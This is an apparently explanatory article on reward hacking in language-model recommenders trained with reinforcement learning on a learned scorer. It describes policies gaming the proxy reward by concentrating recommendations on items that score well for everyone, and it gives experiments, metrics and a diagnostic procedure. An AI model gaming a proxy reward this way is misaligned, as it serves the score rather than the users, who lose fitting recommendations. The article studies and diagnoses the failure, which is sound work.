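# Reward hacking through popular words and items in recommendation models

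## How a recommendation model is trained on a learned score

A recommender system chooses a few items to show each user from a catalogue that may hold millions of products, videos or articles. Researchers and companies now build some of these systems on large language models, which generate recommendations one token at a time (a token is the smallest unit the model processes, often a word or part of one). Developers commonly train these models in two stages. In the first, the model learns to reproduce what past users chose next. In the second, another model scores each suggestion, and the recommender is trained to raise its score through reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded outputs more likely. Some items and words score well for almost every user, so the recommender can raise its score by producing them more often, while fitting its suggestions less closely to the individual.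 This is a form of reward hacking, and it arises from the exchange of suggestions and scores between the two models at each training step.

### Ranking a catalogue, or writing an identifier

The older kind of recommender is a scoring function. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes how the model turns the user and each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar things near one another, and computes a match score f(u, i) for user u and item i. It then sorts all the candidates by score and returns the top few. This is slow for a large catalogue, so companies run a cascade in which fast models cut the catalogue down to a short list and slower models rank what is left. *RecoGEM* (2026), a paper on serving recommendations at industrial scale, notes that an early, coarse stage can drop the item the user wanted.

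A generative recommender generates the identifiers of items to recommend, without comparing the user with every item in turn. In *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023) trained a Transformer, the network design behind most language models, to predict the identifier of the next item from the items a user has already interacted with. The model assigns probabilities to the tokens that make up identifiers and uses them to produce a few likely identifiers.

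Rajput and colleagues introduced Semantic IDs to recommendation. A Semantic ID identifies an item by a short sequence of code tokens derived from its description. They passed each item's title, price, brand and category through a text encoder to get an embedding, and compressed it. They looked up the nearest of 256 stored vectors, recorded that vector's number as the first code, subtracted the vector from the compressed embedding, and repeated the lookup on the remainder with a new set of 256 vectors. Three rounds give a code such as (7, 1, 4). The first code captures something like a broad category and the later ones finer detail, so an item coded (10, 21, 35) should resemble (10, 21, 40) more than (10, 23, 32). If two items get the same three codes, a fourth separates them, as in (7, 1, 4, 0) and (7, 1, 4, 1). Three levels allow about 16.8 million combinations from 768 code tokens. Converting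 embeddings to codes loses some information, and *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) cites evidence that an item's closest neighbours can change substantially as a result.

An Atomic ID is simpler because each item gets its own new token. Hua, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this scheme, which they called independent indexing, in *How to Index Item IDs for Recommendation Foundation Models*. It prevents unrelated items from sharing tokens, as happens when items have arbitrary numbers and a language model splits both 4332 and 4389 into pieces that include "43". But an Atomic ID carries no information about the item, and a large catalogue needs many new tokens, each of which the model has to learn from scratch.

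Without constraints, a model can also generate an identifier that belongs to no item. Developers prevent this with constrained decoding, which Su, Katsman and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing the Trie*, illustrate with a toy catalogue of three items: (1, 2, 1), (3, 1, 2) and (3, 1, 3). The first token must be 1 or 3, so the decoder sets the probability of 2 to zero. After a 1, only 2 may follow. After 3 and 1, the last token may be 2 or 3. The valid sequences form a prefix tree, or trie, which the model follows one token at a time. It usually uses beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial identifiers at each step and discards the rest. In one test by *SIDScope* (2026), 988 of 25,000 identifiers were invalid without the constraint and none with it. Su and colleagues used the same method on YouTube to restrict a model to 20 million fresh videos. The constraint ensures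 that an identifier belongs to a real item, but not that the item suits the user.

### One shopper's history through the pipeline

*MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), an open-source framework for training generative recommenders, includes a sample prompt that can serve as the running example. A shopper has interacted with items (13, 197, 1), (52, 17, 113) and (13, 201, 34), in that order. The prompt lists these three items and asks for the next one. The answer is (13, 72, 149), which shares its first code with two of the three and so is probably the same broad kind of product as those two.

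The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The data record what the shopper chose next, so training raises the probability of 13 after this history, then of 72 after 13, then of 149 after both. Repeating this over all the histories produces a model that imitates past behaviour. Researchers call a model under training the policy, and the SFT start is the policy at this point, before any reinforcement learning.

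In the second stage, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt. Kong and colleagues use sixteen. When they sampled answers at random, they often got the same item more than once, because a catalogue offers far fewer possible answers than ordinary language. They switched to beam search, which guarantees sixteen different items.

Each of the sixteen candidates now needs a reward. The simplest rule gives 1 to the item the shopper actually chose next and 0 to everything else. This rule is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it scores a near miss the same as an absurd suggestion, and when none of the sixteen is the right item, they all score zero and there is nothing to reinforce. A learned score addresses both problems by grading every candidate, including those the shopper did not choose. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Dong and colleagues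 (2026) get this score from SASRec, a small neural network that takes in a sequence of items and outputs a number for every item in the catalogue. SASRec is a collaborative-filtering model, which means it learns from the record of which users interacted with which items, and a reward from such a model is called a collaborative reward. Li and colleagues trained SASRec on the same histories as the policy and then froze it, so the scorer stays fixed while the policy changes.

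The last step turns scores into changes in the policy. Most of the work discussed here uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. GRPO samples a group of outputs for one prompt, reinforces those that score above the group's average and suppresses those below it. The strength of the push is the output's advantage, where r is its reward:

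A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a group of four items with scores 12, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 3, so the advantages are about 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. Training makes the first item more likely after this history and the other three less likely. Every token in an item's identifier receives that item's advantage. Adding 100 to all four scores would change nothing, because the advantages depend only on how the scores compare within the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when the scores in a group nearly agree, dividing by their small standard deviation turns slight differences into large advantages.

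Developers usually add a cost for straying from where the policy began. In the form that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give for language models in general, training seeks to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the output, π the policy and π_ref a reference model, normally the policy before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty for moving. Li and colleagues set β at 0.001 and found that a tenfold increase made little difference to the failure they were studying.

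Their experiments supply much of the controlled evidence on this failure. The policy is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters. It receives up to twenty past items per user, from Amazon data on beauty products (7,819 items) or on sports and outdoor goods (10,052 items). Reinforcement learning runs for 400 steps, with 64 prompts per step and sixteen outputs per prompt, or about 410,000 outputs in total. The scorer grades most of them. In 16% to 20% of the prompt groups, the policy has to produce an item's identifier from its title. These prompts contain no user history, which SASRec needs, so the outputs receive the exact-match reward instead.

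### Outputs that are text

Many systems apply the same loop to the text around a recommendation. *Shielded RecRL* (2026) trains a model to explain why a user is seeing an item, with a reward that combines length, relevant keywords and well-formed sentences. *CoRe* (2026) rewrites search queries for a short-video platform, with a reward from the platform's production relevance model. Other systems write news headlines for individual readers.

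A less obvious case is the user profile, a short description of someone's tastes that a second system uses to make recommendations. Nobody has a correct profile to compare it with, so *DUET* (2026) judges profiles of users and items solely by how well a frozen recommender performs with them. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) rewards a profile for helping to predict the next item and for agreeing with an embedding model's representation.

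None of these outputs is drawn from a fixed catalogue of valid answers. Hua and colleagues consider constrained decoding impractical for long free text because it would force the model into fixed wordings. Kong and colleagues train their model to summarise a user's preferences during supervised fine-tuning, but leave this task out of reinforcement learning because the range of possible outputs is too open. A text policy therefore has far more room than an item policy to find outputs that score highly.

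### Two measures of accuracy

To test a recommender, researchers commonly hide the last item in each user's history and ask the model for a ranked list. HR@10, the hit rate, is the share of users whose hidden item appears in the top ten. NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also takes the item's position into account. With one hidden item per user, a hit at rank k scores 1/log₂(k + 1) and a miss scores 0.

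Suppose a model ranks three users' hidden items 1st, 3rd and 7th, and a fourth user's hidden item outside the top ten. HR@10 is 3/4, or 0.75. The four users' NDCG@10 values are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0, which average to 0.46. If all three hits were at rank 10, HR@10 would be the same, but NDCG@10 would drop to 0.22.

Real HR@10 figures are much lower. On the beauty data, Li and colleagues' policy starts from SFT with an HR@10 of 0.0851 using Semantic IDs, roughly one user in twelve, and 0.0899 using Atomic IDs. A miss is not necessarily a bad recommendation, since the shopper might have liked many items they did not buy next. SASRec, the scorer, has a lower HR@10 than either, 0.0695, when it ranks the beauty catalogue directly. The score meant to improve the policy therefore comes from a model that predicts the next item less well than the policy already does. The advantage of using SASRec is that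 it grades every candidate, but a high grade is weak evidence that the user will want the item.

Both measures work user by user and then average. Neither registers whether a thousand users received a thousand different items or the same one.

### Proxy rewards, reward hacking and popularity bias

Roughly, a shop's designers want each person to find something worth having. No program can compute that during training, so they use a proxy reward, a score that usually comes from a learned model and tends to rise when the real aim is met. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy without improving the real aim, or while harming it. Kong and colleagues suspected reward hacking when they added SASRec's scores to their reward and it kept rising as recommendation accuracy fell.

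Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formally define a proxy and a true reward as hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy rates the first above the second and the true reward rates the second above the first. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that almost no useful proxy could avoid being hackable under this definition, since it would have to match the true reward up to scaling. It is therefore unsurprising that a recommender's reward is hackable in this sense. The practical question is whether training actually raises the proxy while lowering the true reward, and by how much.

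Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking as usually leading to strange outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where its scores become unreliable. Popular items don't fit this description well. A bestseller is among the most common items in a collaborative scorer's training data, and a high score for it may be correct for many individual users. The problem appears only when one compares recommendations across users.

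This kind of reward hacking is also easy to confuse with popularity bias, an older problem in which a recommender favours items that many people have already interacted with, at the expense of the rest of the catalogue. Popularity bias can arise without any reward. A policy that imitates past purchases will copy their unevenness, some of which is sensible because it reflects what people like. The effect was already strong in Li and colleagues' SFT start, before a scorer had graded any outputs. On the beauty data with Semantic IDs, the top-ten lists of 15,750 test users together covered only 43.6% of the catalogue. The Gini coefficient of exposure, which is 0 when every item appears equally often and approaches 1 when a single item takes all the exposure, was 0.916.

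The two problems can make each other worse, because the scorer learned from the same lopsided histories as the policy. But a concentrated set of recommendations is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. The fair comparison is between the policy after reinforcement learning and the SFT model it started from.

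## Detecting and measuring the collapse onto few items

To compare a policy with the SFT model it started from, researchers run both models on the same test users and count how often each item appears on the resulting lists. They summarise the counts with three metrics. Distinct top-1 items is the number of items that rank first for at least one user. Coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears on at least one user's list, commonly the top ten. The Gini coefficient is computed over the whole catalogue, including items that appear on no list.

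### The three measures on five users

Suppose a shop sells five items, A to E, and shows two of them to each of five users. The table gives each user's list before and after reinforcement learning, and the hidden item the user chose next.

| User | Hidden item | List before | List after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | C | B, C | A, C |
| 3 | A | C, A | A, C |
| 4 | D | D, A | A, D |
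| 5 | A | A, D | A, B |

The two models score the same on an accuracy test. Both put every hidden item on its user's list, so the hit rate is 1. NDCG stays at 0.78 because user 3's item moves up from second place to first while user 4's moves down.

The exposure measures do change. Distinct top-1 items falls from four to one, since A now comes first for everybody. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.32 to 0.44. To compute it, sort the n items from least to most exposed, let e_j be the number of lists that contain the j-th item, and take

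G = Σ (2j − n − 1) · e_j / (n · Σ e_j)

Before training, the sorted exposures are 0, 2, 2, 2 and 4, and their weights are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The weighted sum is 16, and dividing by 5 × 10 gives 0.32. After training, the sorted exposures are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 5. With the same weights, the sum is 22 and the result is 0.44.

Coverage stays at 0.8 because A, B, C and D all still appear at least once. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* that coverage treats an item shown once the same as an item shown to everyone. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) uses a stricter count, in which an item is covered only if it appears at least five times. In the small shop, requiring at least two appearances would lower coverage from 0.8 to 0.6.

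The range of each measure also depends on the size of the test. Rampisela and colleagues show that with lists of k items the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 1 − k/n, because one item can fill only one place on each list. The ceiling in the small shop is therefore 0.6, so 0.44 is closer to the worst case than it looks. With lists of ten and several thousand items, the ceiling is about 0.999 and hardly matters. Coverage is instead limited when the catalogue is very large. A thousand users with ten places each can see at most 10,000 items, which is 1% of a catalogue of a million. The number of distinct top-1 items cannot exceed the number of users. All three measures are therefore safe to compare only between models tested with the same users, catalogue and list length.

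### Exposure before and after training on SASRec's scores

Li and colleagues made this comparison in four settings, using both Semantic and Atomic IDs for each of the beauty and sports catalogues. Within each setting, every reinforcement-learning run started from the same SFT checkpoint. They repeated each run with three random seeds and tested the final policy on every test user (19,679 for sports).

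Exposure collapse here means a fall of at least 30% from the SFT start in the number of distinct top-1 items. All four settings meet this definition. The table gives the value at the SFT start, then the average after training.

| Setting | Distinct top-1 items | Coverage of top ten | Gini | HR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, Semantic IDs | 1,317 → 837 | 0.436 → 0.404 | 0.916 → 0.947 | 0.0851 → 0.0843 |
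| Beauty, Atomic IDs | 857 → 544 | 0.325 → 0.237 | 0.940 → 0.962 | 0.0899 → 0.0888 |
| Sports, Semantic IDs | 840 → 169 | 0.269 → 0.152 | 0.960 → 0.990 | 0.0473 → 0.0418 |
| Sports, Atomic IDs | 463 → 168 | 0.163 → 0.083 | 0.975 → 0.990 | 0.0487 → 0.0496 |

The number of distinct top-1 items fell by 36% and 37% on beauty, not far above the threshold, and by 80% and 64% on sports. On sports with Semantic IDs, each top-1 item was ranked first for about 23 users on average before training and about 116 afterwards.

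The change in the Gini coefficient looks small because the coefficient starts so close to 1, which means complete inequality. The remaining distance to 1 is easier to interpret. On sports with Semantic IDs, it shrinks by three quarters, from 0.040 to 0.010. Coverage changes least on beauty with Semantic IDs because, as in the five-user shop, the policy narrowed its first choices much more than the rest of the list.

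Checking only HR@10 would have caught one of the four cases. On sports with Semantic IDs, HR@10 fell by about 12%, a statistically significant drop on every seed. In the other three settings, the change was not significant on any seed, and on sports with Atomic IDs the average rose slightly while almost two thirds of the first-place items disappeared. NDCG@10 was a little more sensitive. On beauty with Semantic IDs, it fell significantly, from 0.0491 to 0.0473, but a team could easily accept a drop of under 4% in exchange for some other improvement.

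### The users who lose

An average can stay the same while some users gain and others lose. To check for this, Li and colleagues ranked items by how many interactions they had in the training data and computed HR@10 only for users whose hidden item fell in the middle three fifths. This left 6,586 users for beauty and 7,563 for sports.

For these users, accuracy fell in every setting and on every seed. With Semantic IDs, their HR@10 dropped by 9% on beauty and 56% on sports. With Atomic IDs, it dropped by 28% on beauty and 47% on sports. In the sports case with Atomic IDs, where overall accuracy rose, the number of users in this group who got their hidden item in the top ten fell from about 73 to about 39. Total hits across all users rose by about 18, so users whose hidden items lay outside the middle group must have gained about 50 hits.

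These counts are small because the model rarely found middling items even before reinforcement learning, when their HR@10 on sports was only about 1%. The consistency across settings and seeds is better evidence than the size of any single percentage.

In the runs examined on beauty with Semantic IDs, the policy was already recommending fairly popular items, and training moved it towards the most popular of them. The items that lost all their first places had a median popularity at the 81st percentile of the catalogue, compared with the 90th for items that kept a first place.

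### Ruling out other causes

Variety might have fallen for reasons unrelated to the scorer. Repeated sampling and updating could narrow a policy whatever the reward. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced SASRec's score with a random number, drawn afresh for each output from a normal distribution, and kept everything else the same. A random number favours no item, so over many prompts its pushes should roughly cancel and leave only the effect of the procedure. Distinct top-1 items ended within 21 of the SFT start in all four settings. The procedure alone therefore does not explain the collapse at the learning rates they used. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model.)

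The number of distinct top-1 items falls further at higher learning rates. With Atomic IDs and a learning rate of 0.00001, about three times the main one, even the random reward cut distinct top-1 items by 7% on beauty and 23% on sports, and SASRec's scores cut them by 44% and 71%. At a tenth of the main rate, SASRec's scores cut them by only 9% and 27%, which would not count as collapse under the 30% rule. A random-reward run is therefore informative only if its settings match those of the run in question.

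Because a random reward carries no information, it cannot show whether any informative reward would have the same effect. Further runs therefore used the rule-based reward of Kong and colleagues, which combines the exact-match reward with a penalty for wrong items that the policy ranked highly. On beauty, the number of distinct top-1 items rose from 1,317 to 1,659 with Semantic IDs and from 857 to 953 with Atomic IDs. On sports, it fell by 6% and 12%. HR@10 rose in all four settings. With Semantic IDs, the rule-based run used a learning rate about three times that of the SASRec run, so the two are not perfectly matched, but weaker training cannot explain why the rule-based run preserved variety.

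Copying the scorer does not seem to explain the collapse either, because SASRec does not itself recommend the same few products to everybody. Li and colleagues had it rank the whole catalogue for the same test users. It put 3,407 different items first on beauty, about four times as many as the Semantic-ID policy trained on its scores, and 1,356 on sports, eight times as many. Its rankings also contain information about individual users, since they reach an HR@10 of 0.0695 on beauty, against 0.0130 when every user gets the same list of the items with the highest average scores.

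On sports, the contrast is less clear than the counts of first places suggest. SASRec's Gini coefficient is 0.961 and the SFT start's is 0.960, so SASRec's top-ten lists are no more evenly spread than those of the SFT policy. The trained policy still reaches 0.990, far more concentration than it could have copied from SASRec's rankings. The collapse arises when the policy trains on the scores, and the authors attribute part of it to the portion of each score that is the same for every user.

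### Other scorers and other language models

Li and colleagues found the same result with three scorers other than SASRec. GRU4Rec processes the history with a recurrent network. A two-tower model turns the history and the item into separate embeddings and compares them. What they call a CTR head scores one item at a time by estimating whether the user would interact with it. The number of distinct top-1 items fell in all sixteen combinations of scorer, catalogue and identifier, by between 34% and 95%. The CTR head caused the most damage. On sports with Semantic IDs, the policy trained on it ranked only 43 different items first across 19,679 users, and HR@10 fell by about a quarter.

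A policy can collapse onto few items even when the scorer it was trained on ranks a wide range of items first. On beauty, the two-tower model has the most varied rankings of the four scorers, with 4,728 different items in first place, or 60% of the catalogue. The policy trained on its scores with Semantic IDs ranked only 502 different items first, fewer than the 837 for the policy trained on SASRec's scores. On sports, however, the policy trained on the two-tower model's scores kept the most items of the four. One therefore has to measure the trained policy, because the scorer's own rankings don't predict how many items it will keep.

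The evidence from other policies is thinner, covering only two more language models, both tested only on beauty with Semantic IDs. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, distinct top-1 items fell 41%, from 955 to 560, while HR@10 rose slightly from 0.0811 to 0.0821. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they fell 23%, from 841 to 648, while HR@10 rose from 0.0744 to 0.0777. The 23% fall is too small to meet the paper's definition of collapse. Coverage also rose for Qwen, from 0.292 to 0.338, so its top-10 lists included more of the catalogue while fewer distinct items appeared first. The number of distinct top-1 items fell for all three language models, but by varying amounts, and none of the models has more than about 1.5 billion parameters.

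### Earlier reports of rising reward and falling accuracy

A year before this study, two groups had tried SASRec's scores as a reward and seen accuracy fall. In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed ReRe, a method for training language models that recommend items by generating their titles. They compared four rewards on Amazon data for industrial products and for toys. Two were exact-match rewards, one with a ranking penalty and one without. The third, a semantic reward, used an OpenAI embedding model to measure how similar the generated item's text was to the text of the item the user chose. The fourth, the collaborative reward, was SASRec's score.

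| Reward | Industrial HR@10 | Industrial NDCG@10 | Toys HR@10 | Toys NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with ranking penalty | 0.1707 | 0.1256 | 0.1125 | 0.0762 |
| Exact match | 0.1705 | 0.1220 | 0.1086 | 0.0733 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.0587 | 0.0394 | 0.0556 | 0.0307 |
| SASRec's score | 0.0889 | 0.0414 | 0.0437 | 0.0197 |

The two learned rewards did far worse. They kept rising during training while NDCG@10 fell, which is direct evidence of reward hacking. The policy trained on SASRec's scores was less accurate than SASRec used as an ordinary recommender, which had an HR@10 of 0.1088 on industrial products and 0.0581 on toys.

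Tan and colleagues did not measure popularity, coverage or the Gini coefficient, so these figures do not establish a collapse onto bestsellers. Their only measure of diversity is the share of different items among the outputs for a single prompt, which beam search fixes at 100%. A policy that gave every user the same sixteen bestsellers would also score 100%. One result does fit the bestseller explanation. With SASRec's scores as the reward on industrial products, NDCG@10 is less than half of HR@10, compared with about three quarters for the best reward, so when the user's item appears on the list, it tends to rank lower. Popular items in the top places would produce this pattern, but so would many other faults. The semantic reward's results are even harder to explain by popularity, because that reward compares each output with the one item the user chose.

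The test that led Kong and colleagues to suspect reward hacking was similar but used Semantic IDs. They kept the exact-match reward and replaced the ranking penalty with SASRec's scores. They did not examine how the policy obtained its reward. The exact-match reward may have given little protection because it adds at most 1 point. In Li and colleagues' data, a typical item's SASRec score has a standard deviation across users of about 2 points on beauty and 1 on sports, so this variation can easily outweigh the exact-match reward.

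Neither group investigated this further, since both had a better reward to recommend. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (May 2026) studied popularity bias in generative recommenders after supervised fine-tuning, but still left the effect of reinforcement learning on that bias to future research.

### Why accuracy crashed in ReRe but not in the later study

Compared with the exact-match reward, the same kind of scorer left HR@10 almost unchanged in most of Li and colleagues' settings but roughly halved it in ReRe. The two experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain this.

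ReRe's four-way comparison of rewards seems to have started from a language model with no training in recommendation. Tan and colleagues trained some models from the untuned Qwen2-0.5B and others after supervised fine-tuning, and their figures for the best reward in the comparison are identical to those for the model trained from the untuned start. An untuned model has to learn from the reward itself what users tend to choose next. An exact-match reward contains that information, while SASRec's score contains only an estimate of it. Part of the gap may therefore arise because the policy trained on SASRec's score never learned the task well, although its falling accuracy shows that it also lost some of what it had learned.

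ReRe also used a higher learning rate, 0.00001, which is about 33 times the rate that Li and colleagues later used for Semantic IDs and three times their rate for Atomic IDs. It ran for two passes over the training data, or about 72,500 prompts for industrial products and 225,500 for toys, compared with 25,600 in the later study. It updated the reference model along with the policy during training, so the KL penalty held the policy less firmly to its starting point.

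The test by Kong and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They started from a fine-tuned model, as the later study did, but used ReRe's learning rate and two passes over the data. Accuracy still fell, so the crash does not require an untuned start, which makes the intensity of training a more likely cause.

In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) took generative recommenders that had been trained with supervised learning and trained them further on rewards from a frozen scorer, the Deep Interest Network. For each user, the scorer ranked 32 candidate items, and the top five received a reward of 1 and the others 0. One recommender, HSTU, predicts item identifiers directly. When it was trained with GRPO at a high learning rate, its accuracy crashed on all three Amazon datasets they tried and did not recover. These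 crashes were usually sudden. In 75 of 88 cases across their repeated experiments, HR@10 fell by more than 0.02 in the final pass over the data.

They blame how GRPO pushes down low-scoring outputs, because nothing limits the push once the policy has moved far enough from the model that generated those outputs. When they replaced GRPO with an objective that limits every push, training on the same reward raised HSTU's HR@10 above its supervised starting point on all three datasets, for example from 0.0627 to 0.0741 on beauty. Both versions included a small imitation loss to keep the model close to past user behaviour. So unstable optimisation can cause a crash in accuracy, and a learned score does not have to cause one. These results only cover accuracy, though, and a policy that became more accurate could still have narrowed its recommendations, as both additional language models did in the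 later study.

No experiment here varies the starting model, the learning rate and the length of training one at a time, so their separate contributions to ReRe's crash are unknown. For someone monitoring a system, falling accuracy and falling variety are separate symptoms, because gentle training can reduce variety without reducing accuracy.

### A diagnostic procedure

A team that trains a recommender on a learned score can check for exposure collapse by following the steps below in order. The early steps need only recommendations from the team's existing models, and the last two need extra training runs.

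1. Save the SFT start and choose a fixed set of test users, with their histories frozen at one date. Generate top-ten lists for all of them and record distinct top-1 items, coverage, the Gini coefficient, HR@10 and NDCG@10. Freezing the histories matters because concentration can grow without a learned reward. In simulations of users responding to recommendations, *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) found that the Gini coefficient generally rose over fifteen rounds of feedback in all four models tested.

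2. Repeat the measurements on the same users at several points during reinforcement learning, and plot them beside the average reward. Reward that rises while distinct top-1 items falls is the warning sign, even if HR@10 is steady. A fall of 30% is a reasonable level for alarm, but the number is a convention, and a smaller fall deserves attention if it recurs with every random seed. Look at all the exposure measures, since coverage can rise while first choices narrow.

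3. Split HR@10 by the popularity of the hidden item. If accuracy falls for users who wanted middling items and holds or rises for the others, the narrowing is already costing some users recommendations they would have acted on.

4. Let the scorer rank the whole catalogue for the same users. If it also puts a few items first for nearly everyone, the scorer is at fault and needs replacing or retraining. If its rankings are much more varied than the policy's, look for the fault in what the policy learns from the scores.

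5. Train from the same SFT start on random rewards, with the same learning rate and number of steps. If variety falls about as much as before, the training settings are too aggressive, and changing the reward will not be enough.

6. Train once more on the exact-match reward. If this run narrows exposure as well, the cause is probably the data or the training set-up that the two runs share. If it keeps its variety and the random run did too, the learned score is responsible, and the next thing to examine is how much of that score is the same for every user.

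## The part of the score that is the same for every user

A scorer may rate an item highly because it suits the current user, or because it scores well for nearly everyone. Li and colleagues separate these two parts by averaging. They write the score of item i for user u as

r(u, i) = m(i) + e(u, i)

The item mean m(i) is the item's average score over a fixed set of user histories. The residual e(u, i) is the item's score for the current user minus that average. All items share the same histories, so no item gets a high mean merely because the sample included more users who like it. To estimate the means, the authors drew 4,000 histories from the training data and used the frozen scorer to score every item in the catalogue for each history.

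### Three users and three items

Suppose a scorer grades items A, B and C for three users. Each cell shows the score, then the item mean and residual that add up to it.

| User | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 = 7 + 1 | 5 = 5 + 0 | 2 = 3 − 1 |
| 2 | 6 = 7 − 1 | 7 = 5 + 2 | 1 = 3 − 2 |
| 3 | 7 = 7 + 0 | 3 = 5 − 2 | 6 = 3 + 3 |

The item means are 7, 5 and 3, and the residuals in each column add up to zero. Ranking by the full score puts A first for users 1 and 3, and B first for user 2. Ranking by the item mean puts A first for everyone. Ranking by the residual puts a different item first for each user.

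The item mean can override a personal preference. For user 3, C scores twice its mean, while A scores exactly its mean. A still ranks first because its mean is 4 points higher than C's.

A scorer might also give one user higher scores on every item. That extra amount goes into the residual, but it doesn't affect GRPO, which only compares items generated for the same user. Differences between item means do affect that comparison.

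### Why some items score well with everyone

Part of the explanation is the loss that the scorer minimises in training. SASRec learns to predict the next item. It converts its scores into probabilities, and training raises the probability of the item each user actually chose. Cheng (2026), in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*, derives the scores that minimise this loss. For a history c, the best score z for item i is

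z(c, i) = log p(i | c) + a(c) = PMI(c, i) + log p(i) + a(c)

Here p(i) is the item's share of all interactions. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of p(i | c) / p(i), so it measures how much more likely the item becomes once the history is known. The last term, a(c), is the same for all items. The middle term, log p(i), is the same for all users, so an item with a hundred times as many interactions as another starts 4.6 points ahead with everyone. That is a large advantage, since a typical item's SASRec score varies across users by only a point or two.

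The formula holds whichever network processes the history, so it also applies to GRU4Rec and the two-tower model, which Li and colleagues trained with the same loss. They trained their CTR head to distinguish each chosen item from four others drawn uniformly from the catalogue. Cheng shows that, with this kind of training, the best score subtracts the logarithm of the probability of drawing the item as a wrong answer. With uniform draws, that logarithm is the same for every item, so log p(i) remains in the score. Drawing wrong answers in proportion to their popularity would have cancelled log p(i).

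Cheng tested the theory on Alibaba shopping logs by training two versions of a simple model, one of which received log p(i) as a separate term. In that version, the part of the learned scores that followed popularity and was the same for every user was 98.6% smaller than in the ordinary version. This is good evidence that the loss puts popularity into the scores. But the shared part accounted for only 1.9% of the variation in the ordinary version's scores, and popularity in the data was fairly even (the top 1% of items had 5% of the interactions). The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how large the shared part is in SASRec.

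Other models show a stronger effect. In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) analysed the full table of user-item scores from three recommendation models. The strongest pattern in each table matched item popularity almost exactly, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 on most combinations of model, dataset and loss. Short embeddings made this pattern more prominent because they could represent less of each user's individual taste. The models also learned the popularity pattern before the finer ones, so stopping training early can leave a model with too much of it. The SASRec scorer used by Li and colleagues has embeddings of only 64 numbers, and its training stopped once validation accuracy levelled off, so both effects may have contributed to its item means.

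Some recommenders also have an item bias, a learned number that the model adds to an item's score for every user. A model without one can produce the same effect through its embeddings. If the score is the dot product of a history vector and an item vector, an item's mean score across users is the dot product of the average history vector and that item's vector, so a long item vector pointing in the same direction as the average history vector scores well with most users. *Closing the Long-Short View Gap in Sequential Recommendation without Cached History* (2026) describes such a shortcut in SASRec on data from the shopping site Taobao, where some groups of items had unusually long vectors. Cheng points out that even with a bias term, training can still put some of the popularity into the item vectors unless the bias is fixed or held close to log p(i).

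Item frequency is also an imperfect record of what people like. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) note in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* that users act on the items a system has shown them, and the system then trains on those actions. Some of the imbalance in popularity exists before any recommendation, because products differ in quality, price and advertising, according to *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* by Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023). The survey also cites a field test at a North American retailer in which a recommender increased sales of niche items but increased sales of popular items even more. A scorer trained on the resulting logs cannot separate purchases that came from preference from those that came from exposure. Commercial ranking models have the same problem. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for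 Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* that these models sometimes score popular items above the one the user wanted.

### How the item mean differs from popularity

The item mean is related to popularity but distinct from it. For SASRec, Li and colleagues found that a linear fit to the logarithm of the interaction count explained 38% of the variation in item means on beauty data and 67% on sports data.

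Cheng's formula suggests one reason: averaging the best score over many histories gives log p(i) plus the item's average PMI, which differs between items. Suppose a shampoo and a beard oil each account for 1% of purchases. The shampoo has a 1% chance of being the next purchase for every user. The beard oil has a 9.1% chance for one user in ten and a 0.1% chance for the rest. The average logarithm is about −4.6 for the shampoo and −6.5 for the beard oil, so the shampoo's item mean is almost 2 points higher despite equal sales. A high item mean can reflect broad appeal as well as many buyers. Errors in the scorer's estimates, which are likely to be larger for rare items, would further weaken the match with popularity.

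These correlations are not directly comparable with the cosine similarity of 0.98 that Lin and colleagues report. Their measure uses raw interaction counts, so a few very popular items dominate it. A correlation with log counts gives much more weight to the rest of the catalogue. The two studies also used different models and data, and the strongest pattern in a score table is not exactly the item mean.

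### Changing the weight of the item mean

To test whether the item mean contributes to the collapse, Li and colleagues changed the reward and kept the other training settings fixed. In the simplest test, they rewarded each item with its mean alone, so the reward contained no information about the user. In a second set of runs, they kept the residual and varied the weight w on the item mean:

r_w(u, i) = w · m(i) + e(u, i)

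A weight of 1 gives the original score, 2 doubles the item mean, and 0 leaves only the residual. In the three-user example, a weight of 2 ranks A first for everyone. With a weight of 1, two different items rank first across the three users, and with a weight of 0.5, each user has a different top item.

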